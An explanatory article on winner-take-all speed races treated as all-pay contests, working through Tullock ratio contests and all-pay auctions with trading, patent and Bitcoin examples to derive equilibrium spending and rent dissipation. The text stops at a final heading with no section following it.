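# Winner-take-all speed races as all-pay contests: how much racers spend, and what it depends on

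## What is a winner-take-all speed race, and what does it mean to solve one?

A winner-take-all speed race is a competition in which several players pay to be faster than one another, one of them takes the whole prize, and the rest normally lose whatever they spent. Trading firms race for short-lived price gaps, laboratories race for patents, and Bitcoin miners race to add the next block of transactions to the currency's ledger. Economists analyze such races as contests, which are games where players spend money or effort to raise their chance of winning a prize. Contest theorists try to predict how much each player will spend, and how that amount changes when speed gets more expensive, the prize grows or more racers enter.

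Two trading firms watch the same stock index. The price of a futures contract on the index jumps in Chicago, and for a few milliseconds (thousandths of a second) shares in a fund that tracks the index still sell at their old price in New York. The firm whose order reaches New York first buys at the old price and makes 100 dollars. By the time the other firm's order arrives, the cheap shares are gone. Both firms saw the jump and knew how to profit from it, so the faster connection decided which one won, and each firm had to pay for its connection beforehand.

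The example is simplified, but firms do spend money this way. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, describe a cable that Spread Networks laid in a nearly straight line between New York and Chicago in 2010, at an estimated cost of 300 million dollars. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Trading firms reportedly paid as much as 300,000 dollars a month to use it, according to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, but microwave links soon made it obsolete. Budish and colleagues found about a thousand price gaps a day between one index future and one fund, worth some 75 million dollars a year, or roughly 300 dollars each. Because a firm uses its connection for many trades, the cost of speed in the example is the share of the connection's price that falls on a single gap.

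Let V be the value of winning (here 100), n the number of racers (here two), s a racer's speed, and C(s) the cost of that speed. The cost is sunk, so the firm can't recover it whether it wins or loses. The winner ends up with V − C(s) and a loser with −C(s), so a firm whose chance of winning is p expects p·V − C(s). A firm that spends 30 dollars for an even chance expects 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 dollars. This assumes the firm is risk neutral, meaning it judges a gamble only by its average result.

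### What speed costs

The cost elasticity of speed, written β, is the percentage rise in cost when speed rises by one percent. It is constant when the cost of speed s is C(s) = c·s^β, where c is the cost of one unit of speed. Doubling speed doubles its cost at β = 1 and quadruples it at β = 2. If a connection costs 10 dollars, one twice as fast costs 40 dollars at β = 2 and 80 dollars at β = 3. A higher β also means that extra spending buys less extra speed. A firm that doubles its spending gets 41 percent more speed at β = 2, but only 19 percent more at β = 4.

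Constant elasticity is a common assumption because it keeps the algebra short. Mamageishvili and Schlegel (2023), in *Shared Sequencing and Latency Competition as a Noisy Contest*, use it for two traders who race to exploit a price gap between blockchains, with β above 1, so that each further gain in speed costs more than the last. They suggest estimating β from data. However, constant elasticity can only approximate costs over some range. Light needs about 4 milliseconds to travel between Chicago and New York, so a round trip takes at least roughly 8, and by 2013 microwave links had already reached 8.5. Close to that limit, the next small gain costs far more than any fixed β would imply, and no amount of spending can bring the time below it.

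### Best responses and equilibrium

A racer's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each racer, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. Solving a race means finding its Nash equilibria and working out how much each racer spends in them. The method assumes that racers are self-interested and that each takes the others' strategies as fixed, but not that they like the outcome.

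Suppose a network company offers only one speed upgrade, which costs each firm 30 dollars. The faster of our two firms always wins, and equally fast firms have equal chances. If neither firm upgrades, each expects 50 dollars. If only one upgrades, it makes 70 and the other makes nothing. If both do, each expects 20. Each firm does better by upgrading, whether its rival stays slow (70 instead of 50) or upgrades (20 instead of 0). So both upgrade, and both are worse off than if neither had. Budish and colleagues find the same structure in their model of the real trading race and call it a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms would all gain from a binding promise not to invest in speed, but without one each has a reason to invest.

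Now the company also offers an even faster connection for 60 dollars. The table shows a firm's expected payoff for each combination of its own spending and its rival's.

| Own spending | Rival spends 0 | Rival spends 30 | Rival spends 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | 20 | −30 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | −10 |

The best response to 0 is 30, the best response to 30 is 60, and the best response to 60 is to give up and spend 0. For any pair of fixed choices, then, at least one firm would do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, in which each firm chooses one speed for certain. It does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each firm draws its speed at random from a distribution it chooses. Here each firm spends 0 with probability 40 percent, 30 with probability 20 percent and 60 with probability 40 percent. Against a rival who does this,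 all three choices earn 20 dollars on average, so neither firm can do better by changing its plan. (Spending 60, for instance, yields 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 40 − 0.4 × 10 = 20.) The firms don't have to randomize deliberately, as long as neither can predict the other's choice.

In both versions the two firms follow the same strategy, so the equilibrium is symmetric. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, use a general theorem that any game with identical players and a finite list of options has a symmetric equilibrium, though possibly a mixed one. With identical racers, one therefore needs to find only one strategy.

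Two numbers summarize the spending in a solved race. Rent dissipation is the racers' total spending as a share of the prize. With the single upgrade it is 60 percent, since the firms together spend 60 dollars on a prize of 100. With two upgrades it also averages 60 percent, but total spending in any one race can range from 0 to 120 dollars. The value elasticity is the percentage change in equilibrium spending, or in equilibrium speed, when V rises by one percent. If raising the prize from 100 dollars to 110 raised each firm's spending from 30 dollars to 33, the value elasticity of spending would be 1.

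That total of 120 dollars exceeds the prize, and it occurs 16 percent of the time, when both firms draw 60. Average spending in equilibrium cannot exceed the prize, however. Baye and colleagues explain that no player accepts a negative expected payoff, because a player can always bid zero and lose nothing, and that the players' payoffs add up to the prize minus what they spend. Hillman and Long (2017), in *The social cost of contestable benefits*, conclude that spending can exceed the prize as a rule only if some emotion or irrationality is at work.

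### Where the "rent" comes from

The word "rent" comes from a dispute about monopoly. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists tried to measure what monopolies and tariffs cost society, and their estimates were tiny. Two of the estimates put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. Gordon Tullock began his 1967 article *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* with this puzzle. Economists usually counted only the purchases that high prices discourage. They left out the monopolist's profit because they saw it as money that merely passes from customers to owners.

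Tullock's objection was that firms spend real resources to get into a position where they can collect a monopoly profit. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, retells the argument with a firm that earns almost nothing under competition, would earn 100 dollars as a monopolist, and can drive out its rivals for 99. If the firm pays the 99 dollars, its books, properly kept, show a profit of one dollar. A statistician looking for monopoly profits would find next to none, even though 99 dollars' worth of resources had been used up. Similarly, theft only moves the stolen goods from one person to another, but the thief's time and tools, and whatever the victim spends on protection, produce nothing. Hillman and Long emphasize that would-be thieves use up these resources before anyone knows which of them will succeed. Losing racers also use up resources before anyone knows who will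 win.

Three journals rejected Tullock's article, two on the grounds that it was wrong and the third because its editor thought the ideas were already well known. The *Western Economic Journal*, then new and obscure, accepted it. In 1974 Anne Krueger published essentially the same theory, apparently without having seen Tullock's, and called it "rent-seeking". A rent in this sense is a privileged benefit that a competitive market would not provide.

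The 99-dollar story has a single investor and a certain outcome, so it doesn't show how much several rivals would spend. Early estimates assumed that rivals' total spending would equal the full value of the rent. In 1980 Tullock replaced that assumption with a model in which two players bid for a political favor of known value. Both pay their bids whether or not they win, and a higher bid improves a player's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. He could then calculate how much of the rent would be dissipated.

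Economists studying innovation were building similar models at about the same time. In the patent race in Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), each firm's research budget buys it a random completion date, and the earliest date wins. Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982) let firms adjust their effort during the race. Firms lose their research investment whether or not they win. Reinganum's cost function is quadratic (β = 2), and the paper notes that any other constant elasticity gives the same qualitative results. A patent race also shows why dissipation differs from waste, because the spending may produce a useful invention, whereas society gets little more than three milliseconds from the trading race.

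### Three rules for picking the winner

A race needs a prize, a cost function, and a rule that turns speeds into chances of winning. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) divides contest research into three branches by the form of this rule.

In a ratio contest, also called a Tullock contest, a racer's chance of winning is s^r divided by the sum of all racers' s^r. With r = 1, chances are proportional to speed. Bitcoin comes very close to this, since a miner's chance of adding the next block and collecting the reward is proportional to its computing effort. A miner with 5 percent of the network's computing effort wins 5 percent of the time. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) calls the Tullock contest an exact model of the game as long as the miners are risk neutral. Loury's patent race leads to the same formula. If each firm has a constant chance per day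 of making the breakthrough, its chance of being first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly the odds of winning respond to speed. The effective decisiveness, R = r/β, measures how strongly the odds respond to money. For example, if r = 1 and β = 2, R is one half. A firm that spends twice as much as its rival is then only 1.41 times as fast, so its chance of winning is 59 percent, compared with 67 percent if it were twice as fast. Tullock's 1980 formula applies its exponent directly to the money bid, so that exponent corresponds to R.

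In an all-pay auction, the highest effort wins for certain and everyone pays for their effort. For its 2005 Grand Challenge, the US defense research agency DARPA offered 2 million dollars for the fastest driverless vehicle to cover a 132-mile desert course in under ten hours, an award rule that fits the definition exactly. Five teams finished, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge* page, and Stanford's won with a time of 6 hours and 53 minutes. But a team's budget surely determined its time much less closely than the model assumes. DARPA could also keep the prize if no vehicle completed the course, as happened in 2004, whereas in the standard models somebody always wins.

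The third rule, the additive-noise contest, adds luck to speed: the racer with the highest sum of speed and a random term wins. Mamageishvili and Schlegel use it to describe two traders whose messages are randomly delayed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, found such delays in the message records of the London Stock Exchange. The most common winning margin there was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and in about 4 percent of races the exchange's computers processed the winner's message first even though it had arrived slightly after the first loser's. The density at zero of the difference between two racers' random terms, written f(0), measures how much a tiny gain in speed improves the odds of winning when the racers are otherwise level. It is high when the random delays are small.

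For the same pair of speeds, the chance of winning varies widely with the rule. If one of the two trading firms has a speed of 11 and the other has a speed of 10, the faster firm wins 52 percent of the time in a ratio contest with r = 1 and always wins in an all-pay auction. If the difference between the random terms follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, it wins 69 percent of the time.

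### Why an ordinary auction is different

In an all-pay auction every bidder pays its bid, while in an ordinary auction only the winner pays. Suppose the two firms bid 60 and 40 dollars for the 100-dollar opportunity. In an ordinary auction, the first firm pays 60 dollars and gains 40 net, and the second pays nothing. In an all-pay auction, the second firm also pays its 40 dollars, so total spending is 100 dollars instead of 60.

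In an ordinary auction, a firm that values the prize at 100 can safely bid almost 100, because it pays only if it wins. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel 2008) distinguishes contests from such auctions by whether bidders still care about winning when they bid the prize's full value. The auction bidder does not care whether it wins at a price of 100 or loses and pays nothing, but a racer that has already spent 100 cares very much whether it wins. Siegel's definition still covers contests in which losers pay only part of their bids. The loser refund ρ is the share of its outlay that a losing racer gets back, so it is 0 in a pure race and 1 in an ordinary auction. A racer's gross outlay is what it commits beforehand, and its net outlay is what it has paid after any refund.

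A bid in an ordinary auction goes to the seller, while building a faster cable uses up labor and materials. Mamageishvili and Schlegel therefore count traders' spending on speed as waste and their bids for a place in the queue as revenue. Budish and colleagues want stock exchanges to replace spending on speed with bidding too, by collecting orders and auctioning them in batches, for example once a second. A lead of one millisecond would then be worth a thousandth of what it is worth now, and firms that learned of the price jump within the same second would have to compete on price. If two firms both knew the opportunity was worth 100 dollars, they would bid up to about 100 dollars for it. The seller of the shares would collect the money, and the losing firm would pay nothing.

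## How much do racers spend when the chance of winning is proportional to speed?

Economists like the ratio contest partly because it is easy to work with, but in some races, such as Loury's patent race, its rule follows exactly from how arrival times vary.

### A race with random arrival times

Suppose a racer that hasn't finished always has the same chance of finishing in the next instant, however long it has been racing. Its finishing time is then called exponential, and the rate is its chance of finishing per unit of time. If the rate equals the racer's speed s, the racer takes 1/s on average to finish, and the chance that it is still racing at time t is e^(−s·t).

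Racer 1 wins at time t if it arrives then while all the others are still under way. The chance that it arrives within a very short time dt after t is s₁·e^(−s₁·t)·dt. If the arrival times are independent, the chance that every rival is still under way is e^(−(s₂ + … + sₙ)·t), and the chance of both is the product, s₁·e^(−S·t)·dt, where S is the sum of all n rates. Adding this up over all times from zero to infinity gives racer 1's chance of winning, s₁/S. For example, a racer with a rate of 3 per minute beats one with a rate of 1 per minute 75 percent of the time. If the rate is s^r instead of s, the same steps give the ratio rule for any r.

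*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, by Capponi and Zhu, applies this derivation to traders on blockchains that process transactions in order of arrival. Messages suffer random delays, so a trader who spots a profitable opportunity sends many copies of the same transaction, hoping that one gets through first. The other copies fail, and the trader pays a fee for each. If the delay of a single copy is exponential with rate λ, the earliest of k copies arrives at rate k·λ, so a trader's chance of winning is its share of all the copies sent. Speed in this model is the number of copies, and its cost is linear (β = 1).

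Capponi and Zhu choose exponential delays for tractability, but real delays also have a minimum above zero. If the minimum is the same for everybody, it shifts all arrival times equally and leaves their order unchanged. But a firm that buys a straighter cable reduces its own minimum, an advantage that exponential delays don't capture. The derivation therefore fits races in which speed means more attempts per second, such as Bitcoin mining, much better than it fits the race to send signals between Chicago and New York.

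The rule can also be derived in other ways, most simply from a raffle, in which money buys tickets and one ticket wins. It also follows from general requirements. Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 that the s^r formula is the only one that treats racers alike, rewards extra effort, keeps the odds between two racers independent of any third, and leaves all chances unchanged when everyone's effort grows by the same factor. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, credit Derek Clark and Christian Riis with a version for racers who differ. These requirements don't determine r, so its value has to come from data or from a description of the race.

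A ratio contest is also an additive-noise contest in which the logarithm of speed replaces speed. Taking logarithms of the arrival times shows that the racer with the highest sum of r·ln(s) and a random term wins. The random term follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail.

### From speed to money

A racer with speed s pays C(s) = c·s^β. To find out how much it spends, it helps to describe its choice as an amount of money x. Since x = c·s^β, the speed that x buys is (x/c)^(1/β), and s^r equals (x/c)^(r/β). The factor involving c appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of the ratio rule, so it cancels. What remains is

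chance of winning = x^R / (sum of all racers' x^R), with R = r/β,

and the cost of x is just x. A race with convex costs has thus become a race with linear costs and a lower exponent. Only the ratio of r to β matters for spending. Racers spend the same amount when r = 1 and β = 2 as when r = 2 and β = 4, although they reach different speeds.

Now take one racer and hold its rivals' spending fixed. If p is its chance of winning, one more dollar raises that chance by R·p·(1 − p)/x. The extra dollar is worth V times this amount and costs one dollar, so the racer stops adding money when the two are equal:

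x = R·p·(1 − p)·V.

The term p·(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, which means that money has the most influence when the race is even. In a symmetric equilibrium all n racers spend the same and each wins with chance p = 1/n. Substituting this gives

spending per racer = R·V·(n − 1)/n².

Multiplying each racer's spending by n and dividing by V gives a rent dissipation of R·(n − 1)/n. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) derives the same formula. When R = 1, the formula reduces to (n − 1)/n, which *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives as the dissipation rate of the classic Tullock contest.

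### Two firms and 100 dollars

The two trading firms again compete for a prize of 100 dollars, and each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed (r = 1). The table shows the equilibrium for three cost elasticities.

| β | R | Each firm spends | Rent dissipation | Each firm expects to gain | Rise in speed if the prize doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 100% |
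| 2 | 0.5 | 12.50 | 25% | 37.50 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 12.5% | 43.75 | 19% |

We can check the first row by holding the rival's spending at 25 dollars and changing the firm's. If the firm spends 36 dollars, it wins 59 percent of the time and expects to gain 59 − 36 = 23 dollars. If it spends 16, it wins 39 percent of the time and expects 39 − 16 = 23 dollars. Both are less than the 25 dollars it expects from matching its rival.

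Spending falls as β rises, because a higher β makes fast connections more expensive relative to slow ones. At β = 4, one percent more money buys only a quarter of a percent more speed, so a firm stops spending sooner. This benefits the firms. With a very high β, they would spend almost nothing and luck would decide who won each prize.

Doubling the price of every connection doesn't change spending, because c cancels out of the ratio rule. At β = 2, each firm still pays 12.50 dollars but gets 29 percent less speed. If a tax caused the increase, half of the money would go to the treasury, and the firms would use up half as many real resources as before.

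Capponi and Zhu's traders are an example with β = 1. Suppose three of them compete for an opportunity worth 90 dollars net of fees, and each failed copy of a transaction costs one dollar. In equilibrium, each trader sends 20 copies and expects to keep 10 dollars. Of the 60 transactions, 59 fail, and the traders spend two thirds of the prize on fees. The fees go to the operator of the blockchain, so much of the spending is a transfer, but the failed copies still congest the network.

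### A larger prize

If the prize doubles and every racer doubles its spending, nobody's chance of winning changes, because the ratio rule depends only on relative amounts. The last dollar each racer spends is still just worth spending. Equilibrium spending is therefore proportional to V, so its value elasticity is 1 for any r, β and n. Speed equals (x/c)^(1/β), so it grows with V^(1/β) and its value elasticity is 1/β. At β = 4, a prize 16 times as large produces 16 times the spending but only twice the speed.

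This proportionality depends on a constant cost elasticity. If the elasticity varies with speed, the spending formula still holds at a symmetric equilibrium, with β as the elasticity at the speed the racers choose. Cornes and Hartley prove an equivalent result in terms of how much "input" to the contest a percentage increase in spending buys. In races near a physical limit, a larger prize moves the racers to a steeper part of the cost curve, where β is higher, so their spending rises by a smaller percentage than the prize. For this reason alone, a value elasticity of 1 would probably be too high for the Chicago to New York connection.

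### Is there only one equilibrium?

The calculation above found the best candidate for a symmetric equilibrium in which every racer picks one speed for certain, but it didn't rule out other equilibria. In 1997, Ferenc Szidarovszky and Koji Okuguchi proved that the equilibrium is unique in all contests where each extra dollar adds no more to a racer's weight in the ratio rule than the previous one did. With r = 1, this condition means that the cost function is convex. The proof doesn't require identical racers or a constant elasticity.

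Cornes and Hartley give a shorter proof, which also offers a handy method of solution. Instead of asking how each racer responds to every combination of rivals' speeds, they ask what share σ of a given total speed Y a racer would supply if that total were the equilibrium. With r = 1, the racer's own optimum requires

Y·C′(σ·Y) = (1 − σ)·V,

where C′ is the cost of one more unit of speed. A higher total makes the left side larger, so the share has to fall. Each racer's share thus declines steadily from almost 1, when the total is tiny, towards 0. The shares must add up to 1 in equilibrium, and a sum that only declines can pass through 1 just once. For two firms with C(s) = s and V = 100, each share is 1 − Y/100. The shares add up to 1 at Y = 50, so each firm chooses a speed of 25 and pays 25 dollars, as in the table.

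The result has held up in more complicated settings. *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information* extends the 1997 conditions to racers with private information about their costs, their budgets or the value of the prize. This is more realistic for trading firms, which do not publish what they pay for speed.

### When racers would rather stay out

Each racer's expected payoff in the symmetric equilibrium is its share of the prize minus its spending, or V/n − R·V·(n − 1)/n². This is positive or zero only if

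R ≤ n/(n − 1).

The limit on R is 2 for two racers, 1.5 for three and 1.25 for five, and it approaches 1 as the number of racers grows. Above the limit, the formula gives spending so high that every racer would lose money on average, while a racer who stays out loses nothing. With r = 1 and convex costs, R is never above 1, so this problem doesn't arise. It can arise when a small lead in speed greatly improves the chance of winning (a high r), or when each extra unit of speed costs less than the one before (β below 1).

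Two firms with R = 2 are exactly at the limit. Under the formula, each spends 50 dollars and expects zero profit, the same as if it stayed out. A firm that spends 25 dollars against a rival's 50 does worse, because it wins only 20 percent of the time and loses 5 dollars on average.

At R = 3 the formula gives 75 dollars each, or 150 percent of the prize in total. Baye and colleagues explain why this solution is wrong. Small changes from 75 dollars make a firm worse off, so 75 dollars passes the usual calculus tests. But a firm spending that much expects to lose 25 dollars, which it could avoid by spending nothing. If it drops out, its rival can cut spending to a dollar or less, and then the first firm wants to come back in. So no pair of fixed amounts is stable. Edward Millner and Michael Pratt used the mistaken 150 percent as the prediction to test in a laboratory experiment in 1989. The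 correct figure for their experiment is between 97.5 and 100 percent.

With more than two identical racers, raising R first rules out the equilibrium in which they all spend the same amount. Cornes and Hartley show that a pure equilibrium still always exists for R between 1 and 2, though some racers may stay out. Suppose there are five firms, a prize of 100 dollars and R = 1.5. The five can't all compete, because the limit on R for five is 1.25. If three compete, each spends 33.33 dollars, so their total spending equals the prize and the other two have no reason to enter. If two compete, each spends 37.50 dollars, and the other three would still lose money by joining. Total spending may therefore be 75 or 100 dollars, depending on which firms expect which others to compete. The theory doesn't determine which total will occur, and this is a real weakness for forecasting.

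Differences between racers tighten the limit on R further. Cornes and Hartley show that for any R above 1, a large enough cost advantage rules out a pure equilibrium, so in a single race only R ≤ 1 guarantees one regardless of cost differences. When the weaker player's expected prize no longer covers its costs, it prefers to withdraw, and a rival with no opponent then wants to cut its own effort. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, find the same cause in contests that two players fight on several fronts at once.

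### Above the limit

For two identical racers with R above 2, the equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Baye and colleagues proved that one exists by first restricting bids to whole units of money. Suppose R = 3, the prize is 3 dollars and bids must be whole dollars. In equilibrium, each racer bids 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Each of these bids earns about 21 cents on average, and the racers together spend 86 percent of the prize. They keep less when the units are smaller. Baye and colleagues show that a racer's expected payoff in a symmetric equilibrium is at most one unit, so if the prize is worth Q units, dissipation is at least 1 − 2/Q. With 80 units, as in Millner and Pratt's experiment, it is at least 97.5 percent. As the units shrink toward zero, dissipation approaches 100 percent, with each racer's average spending approaching half the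 prize and expected gain approaching zero.

Baye and colleagues could not say what the mixed strategy looks like when any amount is allowed. Ewerhart (2014), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, showed that racers use only certain separate amounts. There are infinitely many of them, and they crowd together towards zero. He then calculated them numerically. For a prize of 100 dollars, the three largest bids and their probabilities are:

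| R | Largest bid | Second | Third | Chance that both firms together spend over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 55.59 (89%) | 7.15 (9%) | 1.40 (2%) | 79% |
| 3 | 60.11 (79%) | 14.35 (14%) | 4.70 (4%) | 63% |
| 4 | 66.97 (65%) | 26.65 (19%) | 13.16 (8%) | 42% |

At R = 3, a firm usually spends about 60 dollars and sometimes 14 or less. It never spends 40, because that is unlikely to win against 60 and is more than it needs against 14. Ewerhart calls this a cost of being "halfhearted". The last column is calculated from the probabilities. At R = 3, both firms spend 60 dollars in 63 percent of races, for a total of 120. Their combined spending is below the prize often enough to bring the average down to exactly 100.

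Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, found equilibria with complete dissipation for a wider class of contests, including those with more than two players. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), identical racers expect to gain nothing in the symmetric equilibrium whenever R is at least n/(n − 1). The five firms with R = 1.5 meet this condition, so if they all randomize in the same way, they spend the whole prize on average. In the equilibrium with two active firms, they spend three quarters of it.

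It was long unclear whether two racers might have several mixed equilibria, in which they randomize their spending, with different levels of spending. Baye and colleagues had found more than one in some games with whole-unit bids. *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2017) gave conditions under which every equilibrium of a sufficiently decisive contest has the same payoffs and average spending as an all-pay auction. *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (Ewerhart, 2024) then proved that the two-player contest has exactly one mixed equilibrium.

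## How much do racers spend when the fastest always wins?

As the exponent r of a ratio contest grows, even a tiny lead in speed nearly guarantees the prize. In the limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1990), in *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, compare such an auction to a sale in which a dollar goes to the bidder whose envelope holds the most money, and the seller keeps every envelope. A race fits this description if luck doesn't affect the order of arrival and racers choose their speeds without seeing their rivals' choices. "Complete information" means that all racers know one another's costs and how much each values the prize.

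### Why no fixed speed is safe

Suppose the network company now sells our two trading firms any speed they like, and the faster one still wins 100 dollars. If one firm spends 40 dollars, the other can spend 40.01 and take the whole prize. The two can keep outbidding each other until they are spending nearly 100 dollars. At that point, the slower firm does best to spend nothing. Its rival can then cut back to a cent, and the bidding starts again.

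Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, prove that no set of fixed amounts is an equilibrium, however many racers there are. A racer that spends something but less than the leader loses, so it would be better off spending nothing. In an equilibrium, all racers that spend anything would therefore have to spend the same amount. If only one racer spends anything, it could spend slightly less and still win. If several tie, any of them could win outright by adding a cent. If nobody spends anything, a cent is enough to win.

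### How racers randomize

The racers therefore have to be unpredictable. Let F(s) be the probability that a racer's speed is at most s, and suppose all racers use the same F. A racer with speed s wins if all n − 1 rivals are slower, which happens with probability F(s)^(n−1). Its expected payoff is

V·F(s)^(n−1) − C(s).

All the speeds that a racer sometimes chooses must give it the same expected payoff, because otherwise it would drop the worse ones. To find out what that payoff is, consider the slowest speed in the range. No single speed can have a positive probability, since a rival could then gain by going a hair faster. Ties therefore have no chance of happening, and a racer at the slowest speed is sure to lose. It would not pay anything for a sure loss, so the slowest speed must be zero, with a payoff of zero. Every other speed in the range must then have an expected payoff of zero as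 well. Setting the expression above equal to zero gives

F(s) = (C(s)/V)^(1/(n−1)).

This probability reaches 1 at the speed whose cost equals V, so nobody ever goes faster than that.

With two firms the exponent is 1, and each firm is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 100 dollars. A firm that spends 30 dollars beats its rival 30 percent of the time, so on average it wins back the 30 dollars it spent. The same is true of any other amount up to 100 dollars. With three firms the exponent is one half, and each firm spends 25 dollars or less half the time. With ten firms, each spends less than 20 cents half the time and only occasionally spends a substantial amount.

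The racers' expected profits add up to V minus their expected total spending. Since those profits are zero, expected total spending is V, and each racer spends V/n on average. For a prize of 100 dollars, average spending is 50 dollars each with two racers and 10 dollars each with ten. Hillman and Samet obtain the same figure by integrating over F.

Rent dissipation is thus 100 percent even with two racers. The early economists who assumed full dissipation had imagined many competitors. Critics replied that contests for political favors often have only a few serious contenders, because few people have the right connections. Hillman and Samet's result answers that objection, provided the highest bidder is certain to win.

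A single race can turn out very differently from the average. With two firms, the faster one spends 67 dollars on average and makes a profit of 33, while the slower one loses 33. Their combined spending exceeds the prize half the time. In the earlier game with only two upgrades for sale, each firm expected a profit of 20 dollars. That profit came from ties, since a firm that spent nothing still had an even chance of winning whenever its rival also spent nothing. Once the firms can choose any speed, they no longer tie, so neither expects a profit.

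Hillman and Samet see some support for randomization in a 1982 survey by Robert Tollison, who reported that results in experiments of this kind were "all over the board". Such varied results fit the equilibrium, but they would fit confused players equally well.

### The same money buys different speeds

The derivation assumed only that cost starts at zero and rises without jumps, so total expected spending is V at any cost elasticity β. In the ratio contest, a higher β reduced spending because extra money then added very little to a firm's chance of winning. In the all-pay auction, even a very small lead wins everything, so a higher β does not reduce spending.

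The cost function does determine how fast the racers go. If C(s) = c·s^β, the top speed is S = (V/c)^(1/β), and the probability that a racer's speed is at most s becomes (s/S)^(β/(n−1)). A quantity that follows the distribution (s/S)^a has a mean of S·a/(a + 1). Substituting a = β/(n − 1) gives

mean speed = (V/c)^(1/β) · β/(β + n − 1).

The winning speed is the highest of n independent draws, so it is at most s with probability F(s)^n. Raising F to the power n makes the exponent nβ/(n − 1), so the mean winning speed is S·nβ/(nβ + n − 1). The table shows the results for two firms when V = 100 and c = 1.

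| β | Top speed | Mean speed | Expected winning speed | Mean spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.7 | 8 | 50 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 50 |

At β = 2, a firm spends 50 dollars on average to reach a mean speed of 6.7, while a constant speed of 6.7 would cost it 44 dollars. The firm spends more because it picks its speed at random to be unpredictable, and when costs are convex, the fast draws cost more than the slow draws save.

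A higher β also pushes the speeds closer together. Mean speed is half the top speed at β = 1 and four fifths of it at β = 4. The firms' spending still varies between 0 and 100 dollars just as widely at β = 4 as at β = 1, so someone who saw only the speeds might wrongly conclude that the firms at β = 4 were closely matched and spent similar amounts.

### Three equal racers need not behave alike

Two equal racers have no other equilibrium, but three or more have infinitely many. In the simplest alternative, one of three firms stays out while the other two behave as if it didn't exist. The third firm then has no reason to enter. If it spent 50 dollars, for example, it would beat each of the others half the time but both only a quarter of the time, so it would win only 25 dollars on average.

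Hillman and Samet believed that these were the only equilibria. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996), the published version of the envelope paper, showed that there are others, in which a racer can stay out some of the time and enter only with a fairly high bid.

In one of their examples, rescaled to a prize of 100 dollars, the third firm spends nothing half of the time and otherwise between 25 and 100 dollars. The other two firms each spend between 0 and 100 dollars. Each spends less than 25 dollars half of the time, with all amounts below 25 equally likely. Each therefore spends less than 10 dollars 20 percent of the time, so if the third firm spent 10 dollars, it would beat both rivals only 4 percent of the time and get back 4 dollars on average. If it spends between 25 and 100 dollars, it breaks even on average. Replacing the 25-dollar threshold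 with any other amount between 0 and 100 dollars also gives an equilibrium, with a different probability that the third firm spends nothing.

Baye and colleagues proved that in all these equilibria, at least two racers use the whole range, every racer expects zero profit, and expected total spending equals the prize. In the example, the first two firms spend 35.42 dollars each on average and the third spends 29.17, which adds up to 100. Forecasting total spending therefore doesn't require knowing which equilibrium the racers will play.

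Speed is harder to forecast. *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions* (Vartiainen, 2007) allows nonlinear costs and finds that the sum of the bids, which are speeds in a race, depends on how many racers are active. With quadratic costs, the average sum is 4/3 of the top speed when two racers are active, and it approaches twice the top speed as more racers become active. The following table applies this model to three equal firms with V = 100, c = 1 and β = 2.

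| How the third firm behaves | Total spending | Sum of the speeds | Expected winning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays out | 100 | 13.3 | 8.00 |
| Stays out half of the time | 100 | 14.6 | 7.53 |
| Behaves like the others | 100 | 15.0 | 7.50 |

When costs are convex, the first units of speed are the cheapest, so firms get more total speed from the same money if more of them share it. But the winner then spends less on average, so the winning speed is lower. This could matter to the organizer of a contest like DARPA's, who wants one very fast vehicle and gains little from several moderately fast ones. When β = 1, speed is proportional to money, so total speed is the same in every equilibrium.

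Vartiainen uses "over-dissipation" to mean that the bids add up to more than the prize is worth. In that model the bids are payments to a seller, which cost the bidders more or less than their face value. Racers' costs still add up to V on average, but their speeds may add up to much more than the top speed. For some cost functions, the sum of speeds grows without limit as more racers join.

The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur. Racers who know nothing about each other's habits seem most likely to behave alike. Firms that have raced each other for years might settle into one in which some usually stay out.

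### How general is full dissipation?

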